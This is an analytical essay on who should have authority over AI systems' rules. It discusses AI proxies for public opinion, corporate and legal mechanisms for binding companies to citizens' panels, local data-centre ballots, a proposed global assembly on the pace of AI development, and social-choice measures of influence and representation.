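If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot never argues, because four of the seven rank that first. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, "when asked" wins by nine points to eight. Revel and Pénigaud use the same pattern of votes to argue that the "collective will" is indeterminate. Even if a model predicted all seven rankings perfectly, somebody would still have to choose how to count them. Revel and Pénigaud add that people's preferences also depend on the options they see and on whether they vote in secret. Elections have the same problem, but voters can know the counting rule in advance and see that it gives each of them one vote.

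Predictions also start from what people already think. Lazar and Manuali object that a proxy trained on someone's earlier answers treats her views as fixed, whereas a good democratic process lets her change them by discussing them with people who disagree. A developer could instead predict what she would think after several weekends of discussion, but Lafont's objection would then apply more strongly, because everyone would have to defer to opinions that nobody has ever held.

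Someone who loses a majority vote can see that she lost and why, but if a model produces the verdict, she cannot inspect how it weighed her views, and another run might have come out differently. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't help much because, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, it can generate a plausible justification for almost any answer and bears no responsibility for it. They also worry about anyone who claims to know exactly what the people want, because such a claim makes opponents look mistaken about their own will. For example, a user who objects to the persuasion rule could be told that, according to the model, she supports it.

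An accurate prediction of users' opinions can give the public influence if the company would have adopted a different rule had those opinions been different. But users don't control whether this happens, because the company decides when to run the model, what to ask it and whether to follow its predictions. A man who has correctly predicted his wife's vote for thirty years still may not cast it for her, because accuracy doesn't give him her permission.

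The best case for AI proxies also rests on permission. Shareholders already vote through proxies without attending meetings. Suppose users could likewise choose to appoint an AI proxy, read in advance how it would vote, correct it and dismiss it at any time. The proxy would have its user's authorisation and be accountable to her, and it might represent her views more faithfully than a politician does. Lazar and Manuali accept that elected politicians often represent their voters badly, and that well-made proxies could offer some of the benefits of direct participation for very little effort. They think the experiment is worth running. A company makes far too many decisions for its users to study them all, so without proxies most people would have no say in most of them.

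Lazar and Manuali's remaining doubts are about what people would stop doing if proxies acted for them. People don't develop political judgment by delegating it, and proxies that work from existing opinions are unlikely to produce a new proposal. These are serious drawbacks if proxies replace elections. They matter less for a chatbot's tone, and Lazar and Manuali themselves say that equality and authorisation are more important when the state uses coercive power than when people choose a chatbot's conversational norms. The persuasion rule falls in between, because a chatbot that argues about politics can affect who controls the state.

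For a decision like that, Revel and Pénigaud would let predictions inform the public and put pressure on decision-makers, but not bind anyone. A panel of 1,000 could use the predictions to identify groups its draft rule would anger, then ask people from those groups whether the prediction was right. The panel would also need to know who built the model, because a company that supplied the proxies for a vote on its own persuasion rule could influence how those proxies voted.

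## Can a company give the public authority, or must it come by law?

Suppose the company draws its 1,000 people by a fair lottery from every country where people use the chatbot, informs them well, and promises to adopt whatever they decide. The panel would then have power over the persuasion rule. Whether it would also have the right to decide depends partly on whether the company had that right to give away.

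### From voters to decision-makers

Erman and Furendal doubt that companies have the authority to democratise AI governance, and they base this doubt on a distinction between two roles. A *democratic agent* decides on policies or laws on behalf of people who have authorised it to do so. An *agent of democracy* strengthens values that democracy relies on, such as accountability and transparency, and needs no authorisation. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already does this by pressing for automated decisions that respect human rights. A company could do it too, by publishing its rules and letting outsiders inspect its models, as long as it isn't just trying to win customers' trust.

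Authorisation can be direct or indirect. Citizens of the European Union elect the European Parliament directly, while their national governments, which answer to voters, appoint the members of the European Commission. Political theorists often describe this as a *chain of legitimacy*, in which citizens authorise a parliament or government, which authorises an official, who makes the decision. A citizen who dislikes the decision can trace it back to someone she can vote against.

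The authority behind a chatbot's rule on persuasion comes from a chief executive, who gets it from a board, which gets it from the shareholders. The shareholders can authorise the board to manage their property, but they have no mandate from the chatbot's users. Erman and Furendal conclude that companies represent only themselves when they help to write regulations. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not become a democratic agent, because its authority would still have come from the wrong source. Companies have influence because they control so much of the market and people trust their expertise, but neither gives them a mandate.

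Governments can delegate authority to private bodies. Under the Geneva Conventions, states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how countries apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal note that such mandates typically go to civil society groups with a moral mission, and they think companies are very unlikely to receive them. This is more a prediction than an objection in principle, since legislatures already let insurers set premiums within public limits. But in both cases a public body delegated the authority, and no public body has done so for a company that convenes its own panel.

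A fair procedure isn't enough to give the panel authority over users, though a defender could argue that it is, and that the company only has to avoid interfering. Suppose a consumer group draws another 1,000 people just as fairly, and they choose the opposite rule. Fairness can't determine which panel binds the users, and the company's preference for its own panel isn't a good reason to choose it. A law that recognised one of the panels would settle which rule applies.

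### The case for starting inside companies

A law may take a long time to pass. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on what government should do about AI. The public seems less divided. Austin cites polling in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. A company could convene a panel within months and change its rule the day after the panel votes.

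The company's staff also know more than outsiders about how the model behaves and what further training could change, and they know what the next model can do before anyone outside has seen it. A company can also consult people in other countries. Nigerians can't vote for the United States Congress, but a company can invite them to join a panel as easily as it can invite Americans.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may now be the people best placed to run a global deliberation on AI. The essay concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, because the participants might not represent humanity and the AI models that combined their views would not be neutral. But most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without abandoning the constitutions.

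The comparison with early constitutions helps companies less than it seems to. People left out of those constitutions could eventually be included because the constitutions set up legislatures that could widen the vote and amendment procedures that no single person controlled. If a company's document leaves out Nigerians, only the company can include them. That makes its flawed start harder to defend than one that the excluded people have some way to correct.

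Being able to act faster than lawmakers is a good reason for a company to act first, but it doesn't give the company a lasting right to decide. A passer-by may direct traffic after an accident, but she has to stop when the police arrive, even if she is doing it well.

### Four ways to bind a company

A company that wants its panel's decision to stick has several ways to tie its own hands.

| Method | What the company does | Who could enforce it | How the company could get out |
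|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Announces that it will adopt the panel's rule | Mostly journalists, customers and staff, through embarrassment | Announce a new policy |
| Contract | Signs an agreement with a non-profit that runs the panel | The non-profit, in court | Pay damages, or persuade the non-profit to release it |
| Charter | Writes the panel's powers into its founding document | Directors and shareholders | Amend the document with enough votes |
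| Trust | Gives independent trustees a special share, with votes they can use to protect the panel | The trustees, and anyone else the trust agreement names | Use whatever procedure the agreement contains for changing or ending the trust |

A company can withdraw a promise, as Facebook did when it ended its user votes in 2012. A contract is stronger, but courts in Britain and the United States usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering the company to keep it. The non-profit would struggle to show how much it had lost when a chatbot argued too hard about an election, so the contract would need to set a sum in advance or be of a kind that a court would enforce directly. Users who never signed the contract might have no claim.

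A charter can require a company to consider the public without letting the public enforce the requirement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to sue over that balance, so a user who thinks the company ignored her interests cannot sue unless she owns enough shares.

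### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than a charter by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share with the power to choose directors. The October 2026 filing combines the trust's share with a new one for the seven co-founders, which Anthropic would issue just before the public offering.

| Group | What it would control | What it could not do |
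|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | Manage the company or vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | Remove the Trust's directors with that share alone |
| Employees | A vote on certain limited matters | Vote on anything else with their special shares |
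| Public shareholders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Outvote the founders when the founders agree |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote on their special shares, except where the law requires one | Influence ordinary votes with those shares |
| Users and everyone else | Nothing | Overrule anyone |

Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave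 the founders with about 2 per cent of the company and the same voting power. That power lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Suppose Anthropic had given a citizens' panel the final say over how Claude discusses politics, and the founders wanted to abolish the panel. The trustees could not forbid this directly, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They would have to work through the directors they chose, who would hold a majority on the board. The board could overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one, and the founders could not vote those directors out by themselves. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them, so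 the panel's survival could depend on a staff vote.

The Trust could therefore protect a panel from the founders, at least for a while, but it is harder to see how it could give the panel authority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them isn't public. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that shareholders could apparently modify or overrule the Trust under conditions that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. If outsiders can't read the agreement, they can't check how secure the Trust is. Lazar's publicity requirement rules out this kind of secrecy.

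The trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US Federal Reserve. An American president nominated Bernanke for that job and the Senate confirmed him, so elected officials did give him public authority, but it was authority to set interest rates. Trustees are more impartial when they have no money at stake, but that doesn't make them anyone's representatives.

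The structure shows that a company can give outsiders a power that its founders cannot take back at will. Another company could create a share whose only right is to veto changes to its persuasion rule, and give that share to a body that citizens helped choose. That would answer Pettit's worry that the public's influence depends on the company's goodwill, but the company would still have chosen which citizens took part and which rule the veto covered.

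### Law as a source of rules

A legislature could write the persuasion rule itself, or it could require any company with enough users to convene a panel and obey its decisions. The second option would keep some of the advantages of a company process, because the panel could work with the company's engineers and revisit the question when the model changed. It would also give voters some control, since they could replace the legislators if they disliked the arrangement. But only voters in that country would have this control. If the United States passed the law, a user in Lagos could not vote out the legislators responsible.

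Baird wants Congress to start by setting up a bipartisan commission on AI, as it did on intelligence after the Cold War and on the attacks of September 11. The commission's members would have the kind of indirect authorisation that Erman and Furendal describe. They would work out solutions, but Congress would still have to enact them.

The law can also give people a *right to contest* a company's decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, included a right to contest certain important decisions that software makes alone. A similar right for chatbots might let a user complain that the model had pressed her to vote for a candidate, and an independent reviewer could order the company to stop. This would make a company's rule against campaigning more secure, because the company could no longer ignore it in practice. But the reviewer would check only whether the company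 had followed its own rules. If those rules allowed the model to campaign, the user would lose, even though she had no part in writing them.

Another route is to train the model to follow existing law, which Kolt and colleagues call *legal alignment*. A legally aligned model that marketed a product would make no fraudulent claims about it, even if fraud law did not apply to AI systems. Legal alignment would give the model's rules a better source than the company's staff. Legislatures and courts have already settled many of the questions that companies now settle for themselves, and in democracies they do so through public and accountable procedures.

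Someone still has to decide which law the model follows. The user may be in Nigeria, the server in Ireland and the developer in California. Kolt and colleagues list each of these locations as a possible basis for choosing, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. They also leave open which areas of law to include and how to interpret them. If the developer decides all of this, it regains a good deal of unilateral authority. It could choose the laws of a country whose people never had a free vote on them.

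Legal alignment also leaves a gap in the persuasion case. Laws may stop people from bribing voters or lying about the date of an election, but in most democracies they deliberately leave people free to argue about politics. A model that followed the law as if it were a person could therefore campaign as hard as a person can, but in several hundred million homes at once, which legislators had not considered when they protected that freedom. Kolt and colleagues themselves describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" and say it cannot substitute for regulating the companies.

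### What voters decided about data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use for AI and other work. Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker. They did so by approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 in their favour (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

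The measures varied widely. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Granville and Piqua in Ohio banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. One community in Wisconsin will require voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million.

Residents chose the question in most of these votes, whereas the AI companies chose it in their own exercises. Montminy reports that 31 of the 38 measures in a September count had reached the ballot through residents' petitions. No technology company had to agree to a vote, and residents had the power over timing and agenda that a company keeps even when it promises to obey its panel. Because residents voted under state and local law, many of their decisions became law.

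Not all local votes on data centers had legal force. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. This overstates the effect, because some of the measures were advisory questions, which only showed officials what residents wanted. In Emporia, Kansas, a county court ordered a vote on a ban but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3* (2026).

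Even a binding vote can come too late. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building one of 250 megawatts there. Giella gives the order of events:

1. In 2025 the city changed its zoning laws to allow data centres, and in December it certified that Prologis could build one.
2. In April 2026 a resident who lived nearby appealed against the approval of the site plan. Prologis says that the city went on issuing permits while the appeal was pending.
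3. The appeal failed in June.
4. Voters passed the ban in November.
5. Nine days later Prologis sued the city. It argued that the ban could not apply to a project that already had its permits and on which it had spent more than $42 million.

Prologis has a reasonable point. If a later vote could cancel any permit, few people would risk building anything, including houses and hospitals. But if the company wins, the people of Trenton will have authority over every large data centre except the one that led many of them to vote. The resident's appeal had come sooner, but work continued while officials considered it. A right to contest an AI model's release would have the same weakness if its developer could release the model before the challenge was decided.

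The voters also had no say over most of what a data centre is used for. Trenton can keep a building out, but it cannot decide how a chatbot argues about vaccines. The developer can also build in another town, whose residents would live with the noise but had no vote in Trenton. No statewide measure went to a vote. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, but they did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by July.

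Local votes may still lead to wider ones. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause on data center construction. Governors can help make statewide rules, though these would again be rules about buildings.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

No town, and probably no single country, can control how fast companies develop more powerful models. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies still cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals won't, and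 the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so each hunter will stay if she trusts the others to stay.

Suppose that in a stag hunt a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes 0. If a hunter thinks there is a probability p that all the others will stay, she expects 4p from staying, so she should stay only if p is above 0.75. In a group of five, if each of the other four is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all four stay is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and she should go after the hare. If each is 95 per cent reliable, the chance is about 81 per cent and she should stay. A small gain in trust can therefore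 change what everyone does.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the laboratories need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The promised evaluators are a start on verification, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators hired by a laboratory to apply its own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

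The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a laboratory expects a lead to let it dominate the industry for decades, its payoff from racing while the others wait might be 6 instead of 3. The more certain it was that the others would slow down, the more it would gain by breaking away. Assurance wouldn't help then, and someone would need the power to punish cheating. The companies' statements in September suggest that they would prefer a shared slowdown, but a company that planned to break away would have good reason to say the same.

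The assembly's authority is a harder problem, because an assembly independent of governments cannot get authority in the usual way. Erman and Furendal would presumably ask who had authorised it. States could authorise it by treaty, as they did for the Red Cross, but it would then owe its position to some of the governments it is supposed to be independent of. The laboratories could sign a contract to follow it, but the contract would bind only those that signed. Landemore would have citizens authorise lawmakers chosen by lottery through a founding vote, but no existing institution could hold such a vote for the whole world.

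The answer depends largely on what the assembly would do. An assembly that reported whether the laboratories were keeping their word would need credibility, but not a right to command. It would need that right to set the pace of AI development. On Raz's account of authority, the assembly could have authority over the laboratories if they all want to slow down but none can do so alone, because each would then act better on its own reasons by following a common pace than by choosing its own. That argument wouldn't obviously give the assembly authority over a patient who might have to wait longer for a drug because development had slowed.

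*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept. That work benefits from slow deliberation and doesn't usually involve diagnosing an urgent incident, so someone else would need to handle technical emergencies.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizens into international talks through existing institutions, by making community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Odyssean Institute. In July 2026 it launched a white paper, held events in Geneva, and published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

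The campaign has organised support and made specific proposals, but it has not announced any UN decision to adopt a citizens' track, and states have not yet given citizens a formal place in the talks. If states did, the assemblies would have the indirect authorisation that a company's panel lacks, although many of the governments giving it have never faced a free election.

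## How can influence and representation be measured?

Even when a contract or charter gives a panel final authority, users need a way to find out whether the panel changed what the chatbot does and whose views it represented. Experts can record their judgments on a scorecard, such as the questionnaire that Ovadya and colleagues designed. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have also begun to adapt the field's measures to AI.

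### A chatbot as a voting rule

An electoral system takes in everyone's ballots and produces a winner. Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system in the same way, as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. They write it as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where f is the system, X is the input, P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences that n stakeholders have stated, and Y is the output. In the persuasion case, X might be the message "I'm not planning to vote". P₁ might be a request from a group of users that the model stay out of politics, and P₂ a request from election officials that it mention the registration deadline. Y is the reply. Many AI systems have no place for such requests, or ignore them, in which case the formula shrinks to f(X) = Y.

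The company isn't one of the n stakeholders, because it decides what f is. If it imposes its own view on everyone, the model represents this as a system whose replies don't depend on P₁ to Pₙ, rather than as a voter who always wins.

A stakeholder may state a preference in only one sentence, and a tester has to work out from it which of two replies that stakeholder would like better. Bachmann and colleagues suggest doing this with techniques developers already use in training, such as a reward model, which predicts how highly someone would rate a reply. If the reward model's predictions are wrong, the measurement will be wrong too.

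### Five axioms and a score for each

In social choice theory, an *axiom* is a precisely stated property that a fair or sensible rule should have. The table lists five axioms that Bachmann and colleagues adapt to AI systems.

| Axiom | What it requires | How the chatbot could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The outcome doesn't depend on which stakeholder holds which preference | A request counts for more when it comes from advertisers than when it comes from nurses |
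| Participation | Stating a preference never leaves a stakeholder worse off than staying silent | Users say that political arguments upset them, and the model uses this to argue more effectively |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one available reply to another, the system doesn't give the other | Everyone would rather the model mentioned the deadline than scolded the user, and it scolds her |
| Majority criterion | The same, when more than half prefer the first reply | Six stakeholders in ten prefer the reply about the deadline, and the model scolds the user |
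| Pareto efficiency | If one available reply is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the system doesn't give the other | Adding the deadline would please the officials and bother no one, and the model leaves it out |

Participation can be written as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≽ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ),

where ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good for stakeholder i as". The left side is the reply when i takes part, and the right side is the reply when everyone else does and i stays silent. The condition has to hold for every stakeholder.

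Some axioms are not obviously desirable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend giving more weight to people with more at stake, but anonymity rules this out. Pareto efficiency does not ensure fairness, since a reply that is perfect for one stakeholder and terrible for the rest can satisfy it.

No chatbot will satisfy such conditions every time, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often it violates them. To score participation, a tester could take 100 messages and five stakeholder groups, giving 500 message-group pairs. For each pair, she runs the system with and without that group's preferences and checks whether taking part made the group worse off. If the group was no worse off in 460 of the 500 pairs, the system scores 92 per cent.

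The score depends heavily on which messages she collects. Suppose 90 of the 100 are about recipes, so that preferences about politics make no difference, and all 450 pairs from those messages pass. The chatbot could then fail 40 of the 50 pairs that involve politics and still score 92 per cent. Bachmann and colleagues accept that their measure would need carefully built test sets, which do not exist yet.

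The majority criterion also has a problem. In elections, it usually requires only that a candidate win if more than half the voters rank that candidate first. Nobody can pick a favourite from all the replies a chatbot might give, so Bachmann and colleagues compare replies two at a time. But suppose the model could avoid mentioning voting, ask the user why, or urge her to vote, and three stakeholders rank these replies as follows.

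| Stakeholder | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' group | Say nothing | Ask why | Urge |
| Teachers | Ask why | Urge | Say nothing |
| Election officials | Urge | Say nothing | Ask why |

Two of the three prefer saying nothing to asking why, two prefer asking why to urging, and two prefer urging to saying nothing. Whichever reply the model gives, a majority prefers another, so the model will violate the criterion. A fair score would have to leave out such cases or compare the system with the best achievable result.

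### A perfect score for ignoring everyone

A chatbot that ignores public input automatically passes two of the five tests. It satisfies anonymity because it treats all stakeholders the same. It satisfies participation because stating a preference doesn't change the reply a person gets, and so never leaves her worse off.

It can still fail the other three if a tester finds an available reply that people would have liked better. But a chatbot can produce too many replies to check them all, and a random sample may miss the good ones. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest a more practical comparison with f(X), the reply the system gives without public input. If everyone prefers f(X) to f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), consulting people has made the reply worse in the view of all of them.

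This comparison can detect a system that uses public input badly, but not one that ignores it. If the system ignores everyone, the two replies are identical and neither can be better, so the tester will never record a violation. A company could therefore publish perfect scores on all five axioms for a model that nobody outside the company had influenced.

A separate test of *responsiveness* is therefore needed. Voting theory has a similar test, which a rule fails if some option can never win, however people vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls such a rule "imposed". A system with a fixed output fails this test. But the test is too strict for AI, since no vote should be able to make a chatbot explain how to poison a reservoir. It is also too lenient, because a rule could pass even if most options won only when all 1,000 panel members agreed.

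A better test is the one used earlier to define influence, which reverses the public's verdict and counts the outcomes that change. Chatbots complicate it because they can answer the same message differently each time, so a change in one reply proves nothing. The tester has to run each version many times and compare how often the model does what the panel wants:

R is the share of replies that avoid politics when the panel asks for this, minus the share that avoid politics when the panel asks for the opposite.

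Suppose the model avoids politics in 180 of 200 replies when the panel wants it to, and in 170 of 200 when the panel wants it to campaign. From the first result alone, the company can report that the model follows the panel 90 per cent of the time. But R is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the panel has hardly any influence. A model that always obeys the panel has an R of 1, one that ignores it has an R of about 0, and one that always does the opposite has an R of −1.

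The test is easy to run when the panel's rule reaches the model as a written instruction, because the tester only has to change the instruction. If the company trained the rule into the model, somebody has to train a second model on the opposite rule. Anthropic's researchers trained two models in 2023 that came close to allowing a comparison of f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) with f(X), but nobody trained a third model on the reverse of what the public had asked for.

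### A fifth of the votes and no power

A responsive model helps the panel only if the company gives the model the panel's rule. The company's decision-making rules determine who makes that choice, and social choice theory has an older measure of voting power under such rules. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

Suppose any change to the persuasion rule needs three of a board's five votes. The company has three votes, and the citizens' panel and a group of outside experts have one each. The panel has a fifth of the votes, but its vote never changes the outcome because the company can pass or block anything alone.

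The *Banzhaf index* is based on how often each member is decisive. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines a voter as decisive if she could have changed the result by voting differently while everyone else voted the same way. Three members voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes. The table shows how many of these combinations make each member decisive, both on this board and on one where the company and the panel have two votes each.

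| Member | Votes on the first board | Decisive in | Votes on the second board | Decisive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 | 8 of 8 | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Panel | 1 | 0 of 8 | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Experts | 1 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 4 of 8 |

On the second board, any two members can outvote the third. Each member is decisive exactly when the other two disagree, so each has a third of the power, even though the experts have half as many votes as the company. By the same calculation, Anthropic's public shareholders would have no power on general matters whenever the founders agreed.

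Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, gives the general formula. With N voters, a voter's power D is the number of combinations in which she is decisive, divided by 2ᴺ. Kirsch distinguishes this from *success*, the chance that the result matches her vote. If all combinations are equally likely, then

success = ½ + ½D.

The panel on the first board has no power, but the board's decisions still match the panel's preferences half the time. On the second board, they match three-quarters of the time. Success therefore measures congruence, meaning how often decisions agree with the panel's preferences, rather than the panel's influence on those decisions.

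The formula also shows that each member of a large panel has little power. In a simple majority vote, D is roughly 0.8/√N. For a panel of 1,000 that is about 2.5 per cent, so each member would decide the result about once in 40 votes. If the panel then casts its two votes on the second board as a bloc, a member decides the board's result only if she decides the panel's vote and the company and the experts disagree. That halves her chance to about 1.3 per cent, compared with zero on the first board.

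An auditor must know the actual voting rules to use the index. Banzhaf applied it to the board of supervisors in Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He assumed that a measure needed 16 votes to pass, which would mean that any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it together and the other three had no power. But the county apparently required 19. The two members with nine votes each would then need one more vote, which any other member could supply.

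A more serious problem is that the index assumes members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. If the company chooses the experts and they always vote with it, together they control three of the five votes on the second board. The panel then has no power in practice, though its index score is still a third. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, explain that the classic index leaves out voters' actual preferences by design, because it measures only the power that the voting rules confer. A generalised version weights each combination of votes by how likely it is, and would correctly give the panel zero. But to use it, the auditor would need to know how the experts tend to vote, which she may not know on a new board.

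Abizadeh and Vetta also propose a measure that counts partial contributions to a result. Under the Banzhaf index, nobody on the second board is decisive when all three vote yes, since the change would still pass if any one of them voted no. It seems odd to conclude that none of them contributed to it passing.

The assumption about independence makes a big difference on large panels. Kirsch compares it with a model in which every level of support, from nobody to everybody, is equally likely, so people's opinions tend to move together. In a simple majority vote among 1,000 people under this model, each member is decisive only once in 1,000 votes but gets her way about 75 per cent of the time. If the company requires 60 per cent support for any change, the chance of reaching that threshold is at most about two in a billion when members vote like independent coin tosses, but about 40 per cent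 in the other model. An auditor who reported either figure without stating the assumption would mislead people about how hard the company had made it for the panel to act.

### Ten principles for two groups

Some panels choose a list, such as ten principles for a model to follow, and the list may not represent everyone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 600 approve the same ten principles and the other 400 all approve ten different ones. If the company takes the ten principles with the most approvals, the list will contain only the majority's choices, and 40 per cent of the people will have approved none of the principles on it.

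*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes an axiom that rules this out. If n people choose k items, any group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of them. A list provides *justified representation* if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same item, at least one person approves something on the list. Here n/k is 1,000/10 = 100, so the 400 are a large enough group. They agree on ten principles, but none of them approves anything on the list, so the list fails the axiom.

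The company could pass the test by giving the minority a single principle out of ten. *Extended justified representation* is stricter. For every whole number ℓ, if a group of at least ℓ × n/k people agrees on ℓ items, at least one of its members must approve at least ℓ items on the list. The group of 400 is large enough for four principles and the group of 600 for six, so a list passes only if it has four principles from the smaller group and six from the larger.

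*Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, always produces a list that passes the stricter test. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first item on it that she approves, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The list with the highest total wins.

| Principles for the 600 and the 400 | Total score | Justified representation | Extended justified representation |
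|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1,757 | Fails | Fails |
| 9 and 1 | 2,097 | Passes | Fails |
| 6 and 4 | 2,303 | Passes | Passes |

A seventh principle for the majority would add 600/7, or about 86 points, but would replace the minority's fourth principle, which is worth 400/4, or 100. A fifth principle for the minority would add 80 points but replace the majority's sixth, which is also worth 100. The highest-scoring set therefore has six principles for the majority and four for the minority, and no one has to identify the groups beforehand.

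The basic axiom is easy to check. For each principle not on the list, an auditor counts the people who approve it but approve nothing on the list. If any count reaches n/k, the list fails. Aziz and colleagues prove that the extended form is computationally hard to check. Computing the winner under proportional approval voting is also hard, though there are good approximations.

This matters for AI because, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, choosing a model's constitution is an election with many winners. They note that Anthropic's 2023 exercise, which took the public's most popular statements, had no formal guarantee of this kind. Even so, the exercise may not have shut anyone out, because popular statements can appeal to both sides.

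An auditor also needs the right data. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) examine rankings like those on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models and vote for the better one. They imagine six models, a to f. In one population, 60 per cent of users rank them from a to f and 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. In another, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, but each head-to-head contest ends with the same 60–40 result as in the first. Someone with only those results can't tell the populations apart and will put a, b and c on top in both. Everyone in the second population then has their favourite in the top three, but in the first, the top three are the models that 40 per cent of users like least.

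Their test is that no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same excluded model to every model in the top k. With three places the limit is a third, so the first population fails. OpenAI's finding in 2025 that people agreed with its AI ranker about 80 per cent of the time has a similar weakness, because the figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements were spread across participants or came mostly from one group.

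### Fairness over many decisions

Suppose the company asks its users ten yes-or-no questions about persuasion over a year, and the same 60 per cent outvote the same 40 per cent every time. Each result satisfies the majority criterion, but the minority doesn't get its choice on any of the questions.

Researchers who study *temporal fairness* assess such a series as a whole. Bachmann and colleagues extend their model to temporal fairness by treating the inputs, preferences and outputs as sequences. They mention proportionality as one standard, under which a group that makes up x per cent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x per cent of the decisions. The 40 per cent should therefore prevail in four of the ten decisions. But the company could arrange this only by going against the majority four times, so proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A company that publishes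 a score for only one of these standards has already favoured it over the other.

Counting decisions equally can also mislead. If the minority wins four questions about greetings and loses six about elections, its share of decisions looks right, but it has lost every decision it cared about. Bachmann and colleagues would like a measure to account for how strongly a decision affects people, which again raises the difficulty of measuring stakes.

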